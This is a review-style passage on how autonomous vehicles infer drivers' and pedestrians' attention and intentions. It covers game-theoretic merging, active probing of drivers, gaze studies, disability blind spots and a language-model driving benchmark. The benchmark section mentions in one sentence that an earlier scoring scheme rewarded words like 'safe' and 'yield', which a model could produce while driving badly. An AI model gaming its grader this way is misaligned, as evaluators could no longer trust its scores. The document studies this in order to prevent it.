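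An autonomous vehicle could also infer distraction from how the car ahead moves. *Classification of Driver Behaviour Using External Observation Techniques for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes software that reports a distracted driver when the car ahead has an average sideways movement of more than 0.3 pixels in the video and is more than 40 pixels from the centre of its lane. The software consistently flagged distracted driving in simulations and road tests, but the same number of pixels represents a larger distance when the car is further away. For a typical camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 40 pixels is 0.4 m for a car 10 m ahead and 2 m for one 50 m ahead. The software could also wrongly flag a driver who is steering round potholes.

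Judging a car's movement also takes time. If an oncoming car comes into view 100 m away and both vehicles are doing 30 mph, they meet in under four seconds. One drift within the lane in that time is weak evidence of distraction. The AV has much longer to watch a car it is following.

Late braking is similarly ambiguous. At 30 mph, a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds travels 27 m without seeing the road and may then have to brake hard. A driver who habitually follows too closely also brakes hard and late. If either is behind the AV, the AV should brake earlier and more gently when possible. The cause matters more when the AV is deciding whether to pull out in front of an approaching car, because an impatient driver has probably seen the AV and a distracted one may not have.

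The biggest obstacle to improving these methods is the shortage of recordings that show what the driver was really doing. As with pedestrians' intentions, labels from onlookers record only how things appeared. Even trained observers need checking, and *Assessing different methods for detection of distracted driving* (Woods, Reagan and colleagues at IIHS, 2023) compared a roadside observer with a camera-based method. Both could detect phone use, which is easier to see than a driver being lost in thought. Labelling a driver as drunk would take a breath test.

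Some researchers avoid the problem by making their own labels. Both *Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Vehicle Perception Systems under Imperfect Communication* (2025) and *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use rules to mark zigzag driving and other unusual movements in simulated traffic. A detector trained on these labels learns to reproduce the rules, so a high score is weak evidence that it can detect real distraction.

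Other software needs no labels because it looks for movement that is unusual compared with recorded traffic. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) reports that such software flagged a case in which a car drifted sideways and the driver behind had to brake abruptly. An alarm based on time to collision missed it. The software also flagged an abrupt lane change, which an attentive driver could have made on purpose. An AV can use these flags to decide when to leave more room, but they don't show whether the other driver has seen the AV.

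## Predicting people who react to the car

A driver who sees an AV trying to join her lane may slow down to let it in or speed up to keep it out. Her response depends partly on what the AV does. The classical design predicts her behaviour before choosing the AV's plan, so its forecast can't fully account for that response.

### The freezing robot problem

Suppose an AV on a slip road has to join a lane of cars travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) with 40 m gaps between them. The AV is 5 m long and keeps 25 m clear in front and behind, so it needs a gap of 55 m. (The worst-case margins of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could require about 90 m.) Its software forecasts that every driver will hold a constant speed and every gap will stay at 40 m. The AV waits for a longer gap until the slip road runs out, and then stops.

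A human driver would signal and move alongside a gap, and the driver at the back of the gap would often slow down. If she slows by 1.5 m/s (3 mph) for ten seconds, the gap grows to 55 m. The software's forecast was accurate only if the AV never tried to merge.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's surroundings become so complicated that its planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that more precise forecasts would not solve the problem, even though with vague forecasts the area each person might occupy grows until the areas cover the whole floor. A robot that knew everyone's path exactly would still find no way through a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder, though they would have made room if it had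 kept coming. In one trial the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together. The software starts with a probability for each person's path on its own, then multiplies in a factor for every pair of people at every moment:

1 − *α* exp(−*d*²/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the size of the safety margin and *α* sets its strength. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and close to 0 when they are about to collide. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path and recalculates.

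With this method, the robot plans as if people will share the work of avoiding a collision. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are heading straight at each other and need to pass 1.2 m apart. If sideways deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the model makes it about four times as likely that each moves 0.6 m as that one of them moves the full 1.2 m. The robot therefore moves 0.6 m and leaves the rest to the pedestrian. If she is reading her phone and doesn't move aside, they pass only 0.6 m apart.

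Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. A robot about as bulky as a human torso, fitted with a sun hat so that people would notice it, had to travel 6 m among diners whose movements were unscripted. They collected 488 runs over about three months. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that forecast each person's movement independently behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A researcher had to stay within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

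Simulated crowds can make such planners look safer than they are. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, found that one cooperative method never collided in a simulated crowd but was unsafe in 17% of runs when they tested it on recordings of real pedestrians. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, which had no collisions in its developers' simulation, was also unsafe in 17% of runs on the recordings. Trautman and Patel attribute this to simulated people who give way too easily.

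A model that learns from recorded traffic could in principle forecast reactions too, by estimating *p*(*y* | *x*, *u*), the probability of a movement *y* given the scene *x* and the AV's own plan *u*. But it can confuse correlation with causation, because human drivers usually merge in front of someone who is already leaving room. Suppose half of all drivers would make room, but the other driver did so in 95% of recorded merges. The model could then forecast a 95% chance of cooperation for any merge the AV considers, even in front of a driver who has shown no sign of making room.

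### Crossing the road as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach the same point at the same time, and neither has priority. The payoffs here are invented, in seconds of delay, with a collision counted as 100 s for each:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car goes | car 0, pedestrian −4 | both −100 |
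| Car gives way | both −4 | car −4, pedestrian 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. This game, known as chicken, has two obvious equilibria, in which either the car goes and the pedestrian waits or the reverse. In a third, each goes with a probability of 4%, which makes the other indifferent between going and waiting. Both would then wait 92% of the time.

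The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium will occur, but a zebra crossing or one side moving first can. If the car visibly commits to going, the pedestrian's best reply is to wait. Game theorists call this leader-and-follower version a Stackelberg game. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes AV planning that uses it as an approximation because it is easier to solve.

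With these payoffs, the car should go only if the chance that the pedestrian will wait is above 96%, since a 4% chance of a collision is as bad as giving way. The car can estimate that chance from how she responds to its movement. Suppose its initial estimate is 70% and it rolls forward slowly. Pedestrians who are willing to wait slow down in response 80% of the time, and those who are not slow down 10% of the time. If she slows, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.03), or 95%, which is still too low. If she slows again, it rises to 99%. If she keeps walking the first time instead, it falls to 34%.

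These likelihoods depend on what the car does. If it had stopped, even a pedestrian willing to wait would have walked, so her walking would have been weak evidence of whether she would wait for a car that kept moving.

Real encounters also unfold over several seconds. In 2018 Charles Fox, Fanta Camara and colleagues described "sequential chicken", a game in which two players approaching the same spot repeatedly choose a faster or slower speed. Camara and colleagues had people play it in a laboratory to estimate how much delay they would accept to avoid a collision. The players were in no danger of being hit, so the experiment may understate how cautious people are beside a real road.

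### How much drivers care about one another

In the crossing game, each player cares only about their own delay. Real drivers often let strangers in. Psychologists describe how much someone values other people's outcomes as their social value orientation, which *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) expresses as an angle *φ*:

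total reward = own reward × cos *φ* + others' reward × sin *φ*

A driver at 0° is entirely selfish, and one at 90° is entirely altruistic. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) uses "prosocial" for a driver at 45°, who gives equal weight to their own interests and those of others.

Suppose that slowing down would delay a motorway driver by 2 s and save a merging driver 5 s. If the motorway driver's angle is *φ*, she gains from slowing when 5 sin *φ* is greater than 2 cos *φ*, which is true above about 22°. An AV that sees her slow down can infer that her angle is probably above 22° and plan to merge in front of her.

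Schwarting and colleagues brought this idea into robotics in 2019. According to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024), they used drivers' trajectories to infer how cooperative the drivers were, in motorway merges and in left turns across oncoming traffic. They then used the predicted trajectories to plan the AV's trajectory, in both Nash and Stackelberg versions of the game.

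The angle represents a desire, so inferring it again raises the problem that several states of mind can explain one action. If the same driver were in no hurry and lost only 0.5 s by slowing, she would give way at any angle above 6°. A driver who makes room might therefore be generous or just in no hurry. The difference doesn't matter for this merge, but it would if the AV then assumed she would also accept a long delay.

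### Probing and steering other drivers

An AV may learn very little by watching a driver who has no reason to react. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) gives the example of a car stuck behind an AV. Its driver might want to go much faster, but a passive AV will conclude that she wants to travel at her current speed.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed an autonomous vehicle (AV) that acts to find out whether another driver is paying attention. The AV keeps a probability that the driver is attentive, and predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted one would each respond to every manoeuvre it could make. It favours manoeuvres to which the two would respond in clearly different ways. If the probability starts at 50% and the driver's reaction moves it to 90%, the AV has gained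 0.53 bits of information. The planner adds this gain to its ordinary goals, which include avoiding a collision.

The resulting behaviour included edging into the other driver's lane, braking in front of her and creeping into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried these situations in a driving simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The estimated probability that they were paying attention, averaged over the probing AV and a passive version, was 66% when they watched the road and 34% when they played the game. The probing AV's estimates were more accurate in both cases, and it backed off when drivers were distracted, for example by returning to its own lane.

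The AV interpreted people's reactions using a simulated distracted driver, modelled as an attentive driver who gave less weight to avoiding collisions. This treats inattention as a preference, like the model that could explain why a driver overlooked ice only by assuming that he liked it. It may work for briefly testing whether a driver reacts, but it would probably predict a distracted driver's next move badly, because she will brake hard when she looks up. The method also assumes that drivers know the AV's plan in advance and that their state stays the same, although Sadigh and colleagues point out that probing could make a defensive driver more aggressive.

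An AV can use the same kind of model to change what people do. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), by Sadigh and colleagues, describes a planner that chooses its actions by predicting how a driver would respond to each. It learned to merge in front of people to slow them down, block two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and reverse slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these tactics, and a user study suggested that they worked on real people. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, found this kind of planning more efficient than treating the other driver as a moving obstacle.

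### What the other driver thinks the AV will do

Reversing at a junction works because the other driver takes it as a sign that the AV is giving way. To use such signals deliberately, the AV has to estimate what she expects it to do, which is second-order theory of mind. First-order theory of mind covers only what she wants and what she believes about the rest of the world.

Suppose an AV is about to change lanes and the driver beside it expects it to stay in its lane. She wants to keep her speed and sees no reason to leave room, so she won't slow down. If she expected the lane change, she might. An AV that infers only her goal can't tell these cases apart, but one that also infers her expectation can signal for longer when she doesn't expect it to move over.

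Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, argue that people predict another car's movement by recognising a general pattern, such as "merging left", rather than by forecasting its exact steering and acceleration. Their neural network compresses the recent movement of both cars into one of a small number of codes, then predicts the AV's next movements using only that code and the cars' current positions. The AV's actual plan is already known, so the aim is to reproduce people's guesses about it, including the wrong ones.

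The network was trained on 2,000 simulated encounters on a motorway and 2,000 on an obstacle course. In an online study, 22 people watched parts of similar encounters and predicted the robot's next three moves. The directions the network predicted were closer to the participants' predictions than those from a similar network without the limited set of codes. The difference was statistically significant in both settings.

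As in Tzigieras's experiments, the participants were observers with nothing at stake, and the study did not test whether an AV given their guesses would drive better.

### How people negotiate a crossing

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, asked how much of this reasoning a model needs in order to behave like a person. They chose five behaviours that earlier studies had observed between drivers and pedestrians. They then built a simple model of both and added psychological mechanisms until it reproduced all five:

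| Behaviour | What the model needed |
| --- | --- |
| Pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a car that is giving way | Looking half a second ahead |
| Pedestrian starts crossing before that car has stopped | Looking half a second ahead |
| Driver brakes harder than necessary and stops short, encouraging the pedestrian to cross | Looking further ahead, and predicting how the pedestrian will respond to the braking |
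| Driver speeds up to claim priority | The same as for stopping short |
| Pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a car that is not giving way | Uncertain eyesight |

A model needs several mechanisms working together to explain why drivers stop short for pedestrians. A driver travelling at 10 m/s, 25 m from a pedestrian, can stop at the crossing point by braking at 2 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² stops the car about 8 m early, which seems pointless if she considers only her own movement. But braking harder makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, and the sooner he crosses, the sooner she can drive on. A model with a theory of mind did not reproduce this behaviour when it looked only half a second ahead, because influencing him brought no benefit within that time.

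The best-performing version of the model predicted the other person's action by working out what would suit them, given the model's own next action. It didn't also need to extrapolate from their movement. The explanation based on uncertain eyesight is that pedestrians slow down when they aren't sure when a car will arrive, because expecting it too late can be fatal, while expecting it too early loses them only a few seconds.

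Markkula and colleagues then compared their models with new data. In a virtual-reality experiment with 60 people and 7,200 trials, pedestrians crossed in two waves in front of a car that gave way. Only models that both combined uncertain observations using Bayes' rule and accumulated evidence before acting predicted this pattern. In another experiment, 32 pairs of people, one as driver and one as pedestrian, met a total of 1,280 times in a linked simulator. The researchers had not fitted the final model to either set of results, but it predicted well how the pairs' starting positions and a zebra crossing affected who went first.

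The model's drivers speed up to claim priority less than real drivers do, and some versions got stuck at a standstill. Markkula and colleagues also accept that people might produce the same behaviour through simple habits, without modelling the other person's mind. Their evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that a forecaster which treats people's movements as independent of the car will miss behaviour that serves to influence it.

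### If the car always gives way

Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, used the game of chicken in 2018 to argue that pedestrians will take advantage of AVs. In the crossing game, a pedestrian does better by waiting if the chance that the car will keep going is more than 4%. Human drivers can be drunk, angry or looking at a phone, so she may well think the chance is higher than that. If she knows that an AV will almost certainly stop, she loses nothing by crossing. If 30 people reason this way during a trip and each delays the AV by 4 s, the trip takes two minutes longer. Millard-Ball thought this could slow the adoption of AVs in cities, but also make streets more pleasant for pedestrians.

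The argument is weaker at short distances, where the car can't stop in time even if it is programmed to yield. An AV travelling at 30 mph needs about 20 m to stop, so a pedestrian still has to judge its speed and distance, and she has to trust that it has detected her. Waymo's mileage shows that people stepping out have not made robotaxis unworkable in the cities where they operate, but its crash statistics don't count the times a car stopped in time for someone who walked out on purpose.

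A more assertive AV could reduce the advantage, but only partly. No responsible developer would let a car hit someone to discourage others, so edging forward at a pedestrian who refuses to wait is a bluff, and regular users of the street will learn that. The case for assertiveness is stronger where people are willing to cooperate once they know what the car is trying to do. An AV that waits at the end of a slip road confuses the drivers behind it and may be in more danger than one that signals early and takes a gap. *Influencing Interactions* reports that planning for people's reactions made AVs more assertive and efficient, and in many settings safer.

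The ethical objection is that other road users never agreed to have the car influence their behaviour. Braking in front of a driver to find out whether she is paying attention is most dangerous if she isn't. If 5% of drivers are distracted, one such test in 20 will involve a driver who may not brake. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept such probing, and said that people might not always react well to it.

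Human drivers influence one another, and an AV can't avoid doing so, since even stopping changes what others do. The harder question is which kinds of influence are acceptable. Creeping forward at a junction accurately signals the AV's intention and leaves the other driver free not to give way, whereas blocking two lanes to save the AV time forces her into a third. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners based on game theory were starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposes that they also count how much worse the AV's behaviour makes things for the other driver. It found that this kind of courtesy helps explain how people drive in recorded traffic, so it might also make an AV easier to predict.

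### A benchmark for hidden intentions

Kumar (2026), in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, tested whether language models can work out what another road user intends and act on it in time. The model receives a text description of the scene, including positions, speeds and recent movement, and chooses an action every half-second. There are three situations:

- At a junction without signals, another car will either drive through or give way.
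- A pedestrian at the roadside will either cross or step forward and stop.
- On a slip road, a car in the main lane will either make room or not.

The simulator chooses the other road user's intention at random and never reveals it. The model has to respond to what the other road user does, because always going causes collisions and always stopping makes no progress. It earns close to 1 point for reaching the goal safely, loses about 1 point for a collision, and scores in between for partial progress. A separate score checks whether the model's actions suited the hidden intention. Neither score rewards the model's written reasoning, because an earlier version had rewarded words such as "safe" and "yield", which a model could use while driving badly.

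Kumar ran six models 200 times in each situation. The figures are the proportion of runs that succeeded:

| Driver | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
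| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Always going | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

A short set of hand-written rules, which make the car creep forward and wait for the other road user to commit, succeeded in every pedestrian and merge run. Kumar gives the rules' junction score as both 0.89 and 1.00, so it is unclear whether the best models beat them there. In the merge, every model did worse than a policy of always going.

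The success rate treats a collision and a timeout as equally bad, so the pedestrian column is misleading. DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.17, mainly because it ran out of time in 65% of runs, often creeping forward long after the pedestrian had stopped. The policy of always going scored 0.61 and hit the pedestrian in the other 39% of runs. A developer would much prefer DeepSeek's mistakes, although a car that made them on a busy street would freeze much like the robot in the cafeteria.

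Harder versions of the junction test included a bluff, in which a driver who means to go first brakes briefly, as if giving way. Qwen's success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and DeepSeek's from 0.90 to 0.60, while Gemini's stayed near 1.00, which suggests that it waited until the other car had committed. All six models tested are small or older, far behind the strongest available in late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current AI can do. The test also gives the models a perfect description of a scene with one other road user, who follows a script written by the benchmark's designer.

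## Whether attention and intention can be read from outside

In Kumar's benchmark, the researcher can check every inferred intention against the correct answer. On a real street, an AV has only what its sensors pick up, such as a person turning their head or slowing down. Every method that infers mental states relies on the assumption that cues like these reveal what a person knows and wants.

Researchers usually assume that a pedestrian who is facing the car has probably seen it, and Kooij and colleagues built this assumption into their has-seen-vehicle model. Pedestrians judge drivers' awareness in a similar way, according to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018). They often make eye contact with drivers before crossing, which assures them that the drivers have seen them.

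A pedestrian's head direction can be a misleading sign of what she has noticed or will do. Software may misjudge that direction, and her eyes may be pointing somewhere else. She may look at the car without noticing it, or notice it and step out anyway.

### How well people predict pedestrians

People have years of practice at reading one another, so their accuracy gives some idea of how much information the cues contain. In *Exploring Collective Theory of Mind on Pedestrian Behavioral Intentions*, Elahi, Li and Tian (2024) showed 120 American car owners short videos filmed from a moving car. In about half of the 70 clips, the pedestrian was about to start walking or to stop. Each clip ended one, three or five seconds before that moment, and ten people judged it.

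When the question was simply what the pedestrian would be doing next, 76% of answers were that she would carry on as before, and only 51% of answers were right. Another group had to say whether she would start doing the opposite, for example "start walking" if she was standing. That wording removed most of the bias, but individual answers were still right only 52% of the time. Elahi and colleagues then combined the ten answers for each clip by vote:

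| Clips | Right by vote |
| --- | --- |
| 1 s ahead | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| 3 s ahead | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| 5 s ahead | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| At crosswalks, signals or signs | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Away from them | 20 of 34 (59%) |

These scores are inflated because the researchers counted a five-five tie as correct. Under that rule, ten people tossing coins would score 62%, and ten independent observers who were each right 52% of the time would score 67%, which is what the group scored overall. Only the one-second result stands out, and it could be luck, since coin-tossers would get about 15 of the 24 clips right. Neither the prediction horizon nor the type of location made a statistically significant difference. A score of 58% doesn't support Elahi and colleagues' conclusion that crowds beat algorithms at longer horizons.

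The votes also suggest that the observers barely agreed with one another. If all ten had judged each clip the same way, the vote would have been right about as often as a single observer.

The test was deliberately hard, since a guess of "no change" would usually be right in ordinary traffic. But a car most needs a forecast when somebody is about to change what they are doing, and on these clips people predicted poorly more than a second ahead.

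One observer can also change her mind repeatedly about the same person. *Human Cognition Models to Inspire AVs in Interaction Scenes*, from NC State's Intelligent Cognitive Ergonomics Lab, gives the example of a child standing between two lanes of traffic. At first the viewer was unsure whether he would cross in front of the car. After five seconds she thought he would not, and two seconds later, when he began moving back and forth, she thought he would. Within another two seconds she changed back because he had started running the other way. Her last answer was correct, but by then she was describing what he was doing rather than predicting it.

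### Signals in ordinary traffic

Road users seem to signal to one another only rarely, so software has more need to interpret posture. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Two drivers flashed their lights and nobody sounded a horn. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. Most sites had a 50 km/h speed limit, and people may signal more on slower streets.

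The observers worked in pairs beside the road, one watching the pedestrian and the other the driver. They had planned to record whether the two clearly made eye contact, but dropped the category after a week of practice because they could not be sure. If trained people standing a few metres away can't tell, there is reason to doubt eye-contact labels made from video taken from a car.

Observers could record whether pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, and 89% did. Because nearly everyone looks, looking does little to distinguish pedestrians who will cross from those who will wait. Failing to look is rarer and probably gives the car more information.

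Lee and colleagues also questioned 144 pedestrians straight after they crossed. Only 27% said they had used eye contact to show they meant to cross, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. They mostly relied on the vehicle's speed and distance, which is encouraging for forecasting from movement alone.

### Whether pedestrians can see the driver

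*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer et al., 2019) found that 66% of participants said they tried to make eye contact with drivers when crossing without traffic lights, and 79% believed that pedestrians could see through a windscreen well enough to do so. The study then tested whether pedestrians could see that well.

In one study, researchers photographed one car in nine kinds of lighting at distances from 5 to 30 m. They asked 180 people recruited online whether they could see a driver in the car, and another 180 whether they could see where the driver was looking. People could not tell whether there was a driver in 71% of cases, and could not see where he was looking in 87%. At 15 m, 91% could not see where he was looking. Those who thought they could were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two possible answers.

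A car at 25 mph covers 30 m in 2.7 s, and AlAdawy and colleagues argue that nearly all pedestrians have decided to cross before a car at that speed is close enough for them to see the driver. The share of participants who believed eye contact was possible fell from 79% to 53% after the experiment.

The participants looked at still photographs on their own screens, which may make a driver harder to see than on a street. Other experiments found that eye contact matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes a field experiment with 2,560 drivers, in which more drivers stopped when a pedestrian at a crossing stared at their faces than when she looked above their heads. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), people watching videos of an approaching car were more likely to judge it safe to cross while the driver made eye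 contact.

The results are compatible if, as AlAdawy and colleagues suggest, people look at a car both to see what it is doing and to let the driver know that they want to cross. A pedestrian can stare at a windscreen to make the driver stop even if the pedestrian cannot see the driver.

An autonomous vehicle can't assume that a long look means a person will wait, because the person may be demanding priority and about to take it.

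These findings also cast doubt on labelling recordings by asking pedestrians what they were thinking. If most people are wrong about whether they can see a driver's eyes, their accounts of why they crossed may be wrong too.

### What gaze adds to movement

Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, measured how much gaze data improves forecasts of a pedestrian's path. Fifty-one people wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes and walked across a simulated shopping street while a driverless shuttle approached at 15 km/h. The shuttle came from behind the pedestrian's shoulder at an approach angle of 45°, from the side at 90° and from ahead at 135°.

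The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast each person's path two seconds ahead from the previous two seconds. They then added one kind of information at a time and compared the final displacement error:

| Information given to the network | Error after 2 s | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement and distance to the shuttle | 23.90 cm | |
| + whether the person is looking at a shuttle | 24.12 cm | 0.9% worse |
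| + head direction | 23.19 cm | 3.0% better |
| + gaze direction | 22.95 cm | 4.0% better |
| + the situation (such as approach angle and whether the shuttle gives way) | 22.66 cm | 5.2% better |
| + gaze direction and the situation | 21.88 cm | 8.5% better |

Gaze direction reduced the error by about 1 cm, only a quarter of a centimetre more than head direction did. Two of the three statistical tests of that difference are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both reductions are also slightly overstated, because each is the best result from several ways of encoding the cue.

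Gaze reduced the error by 5.4% when the shuttle approached at 45°, 2.7% at 90° and 3.8% at 135°. Head direction reduced it by 3.1%, 2.4% and 3.4% at the same angles. At 45° people had to turn to see the shuttle, and some moved their eyes much further than their heads, so head direction was a poorer guide to where they were looking. When the shuttle came from ahead, eyes and head pointed in nearly the same direction.

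Knowing whether someone was looking at a shuttle didn't help predict their path at all, which is striking because a has-seen-vehicle model tries to establish something close to this. Li and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no label discards the direction and timing of eye movements. Another explanation is that everybody in the experiment knew a shuttle was coming, so the label could not separate aware pedestrians from unaware ones. The study therefore shows that gaze helps a little in predicting the path of someone who knows about the vehicle, but leaves open how much it would help with someone who doesn't.

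Gaze would also be hard to measure with a car's cameras. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a head 16 cm wide covers four pixels at 40 m, and an eye covers less than one. A long-range camera with five times the focal length gives 20 pixels for the head and about four for the eye. That may be enough to estimate head direction but is hardly enough for gaze. Li and colleagues' results suggest that, on average, the car loses little by using head direction instead.

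### Looking and noticing

Even a perfect measurement of gaze would show only where a pedestrian's eyes are pointing. People can look straight at something and fail to notice it because they are paying attention to something else, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness. A pedestrian may also notice a car and misjudge its speed, or notice the first of two cars and miss the second.

The opposite mistake, inferring that a pedestrian hasn't noticed the car when she has, is probably more common. A researcher quoted by Driving Vision News says that pedestrians look away about a second before they cross. Many have already checked the road, which is why Kooij and colleagues' model takes earlier looks into account. But the pedestrian may not have been in the car's view when she looked. She may also have heard the car, or seen it moving in her peripheral vision without turning her head.

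Knowing that a pedestrian is aware of a vehicle isn't enough to predict what she will do either. In the virtual-reality study, people had the best view of the shuttle when it approached from ahead, but they also passed closest to it then, at 99 cm on average compared with 125 cm when it came from the side. Li and colleagues think that people who saw it early committed to crossing and accepted a smaller margin.

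### People whose cues mislead

For some people, the usual link between cues and mental states is weak or reversed.

A blind pedestrian may face straight ahead while listening to traffic, or turn an ear towards a car and so look away from it. Her head direction doesn't indicate whether she has noticed the car, and a quiet electric one may be hard for her to hear. A white cane or guide dog is a much better cue, and a car that detects either can follow a simple rule to give way, without estimating what she knows.

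Software can misjudge where a wheelchair user is heading. Treviranus (2017), in *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!*, describes a friend called Adam who travels backwards in his wheelchair, pushing with his feet and craning his neck to see behind him. He moves faster than most pedestrians, on a path that can look erratic. A forecaster that inferred heading from body direction would predict the opposite of his actual direction.

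DREDF, an American disability rights organisation, reports what is apparently the same case. When a researcher tested a model on images of the friend, the model did not recognise a person and indicated that the car should drive on through the junction, which would have caused a collision. According to 1Cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier*, a brief second-hand summary, later models trained on images of wheelchair users made the same error with "greater confidence", because they had learned that wheelchairs move forwards.

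This anecdote is about unnamed models from years ago, so it doesn't show how often today's cars would fail. But the mechanism is plausible, and more accurate head readings had a similar effect on Kooij and colleagues' model.

Researchers sometimes define pedestrians in a way that excludes wheelchair users. Camara and colleagues' review of pedestrian models, for example, defines pedestrians as people who walk.

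Children are nearly absent from the evidence too. Lee and colleagues' observers judged only 12 of about 700 pedestrians to be under 13, and Li and colleagues' youngest participant was 21. These studies therefore can't establish whether a child who has looked at a car has understood that it won't stop.

Customs also differ from place to place. Lee and colleagues' three ordinary junctions, where drivers had priority, show this well:

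| Junction | Looked towards the vehicle | Slowed or stopped | Kept their pace while crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds | 88% | 85% | 41% |
| Munich | 88% | 78% | 21% |
| Athens | 86% | 56% | 84% |

Pedestrians looked about equally often in all three cities, but those in Athens were much less likely to slow down. A model trained in Leeds to predict what people do after looking at a car would overestimate how many pedestrians in Athens wait. The junctions also differed in layout and traffic, and most of the Leeds pedestrians were young adults near a university, so the gap isn't purely cultural. For predicting behaviour, the cause matters less than the fact that the same cue can lead to different behaviour in another neighbourhood or country.

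### Shifting the odds

Supporters of mental-state methods can reply that an unreliable cue is still useful if it changes a probability by the right amount. Camara and colleagues suggest connecting all of an AV's software in this way, so that a pedestrian detector passes a probability to a gesture recogniser, which passes its own probabilities to a model of behaviour, which influences steering and speed. Weak evidence then has a small effect, and the software never has to treat it as certain that somebody has seen the car.

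The reply is sound when the software knows how reliable a cue is for the person in view. Suppose a car's software estimates a 50% chance that a pedestrian has seen the car, and she then turns her head towards it. Nine people in ten have a 90% chance of turning their heads if they have seen the car and a 10% chance if they haven't. The tenth has a 50% chance either way. Overall, 86% of people who have seen the car turn their heads, compared with 14% of those who haven't, so software that has learned these averages will raise its estimate to 86%.

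The estimate is correct on average, so a test on the whole population would find nothing wrong. But for the one person in ten whose head turns don't indicate whether she is aware, the risk that she is unaware should have stayed at 50%, and the software puts it at 14%. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because she is in a minority. The software needs recordings of enough people like her and a cue that identifies them, such as a cane, a wheelchair or a small child's height.

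Developers can also limit the damage by giving less weight to cues that somebody is aware than to cues that she is not. The vehicle would then slow unnecessarily more often, which could cancel much of the inference's intended benefit.

### Telling people what the car will do

A car can also try to change what a pedestrian believes, which may be easier than inferring it. Several companies have tried to do this with displays. Driving Vision News describes vans from the now-defunct Drive.ai with screens that showed messages such as "Waiting for you to cross". It also describes a light bar that Ford tested on a vehicle's roof in 2019.

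Lights can be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which participants rated the same combination of a pulsing light and a fast sound as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". A pedestrian who misreads the signal is worse off than with no signal.

In some trials, Li and colleagues' shuttle displayed a green pedestrian symbol if it was going to stop and a red one if it was not. People crossed in front of the first shuttle in 62% of trials with the display and 66% without it. The researchers conclude that the display had little effect, perhaps because the shuttle's braking was already clear. However, the comparison combines green symbols, which should encourage crossing, with red ones, which should discourage it, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

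When the shuttle gave way, 98% of people crossed in front of it, compared with 30% when it kept its speed. Slowing early and visibly therefore signals to pedestrians that a vehicle is yielding, without translation or explanation. It is also a precaution, because a pedestrian who misreads the signal still faces a slower car.

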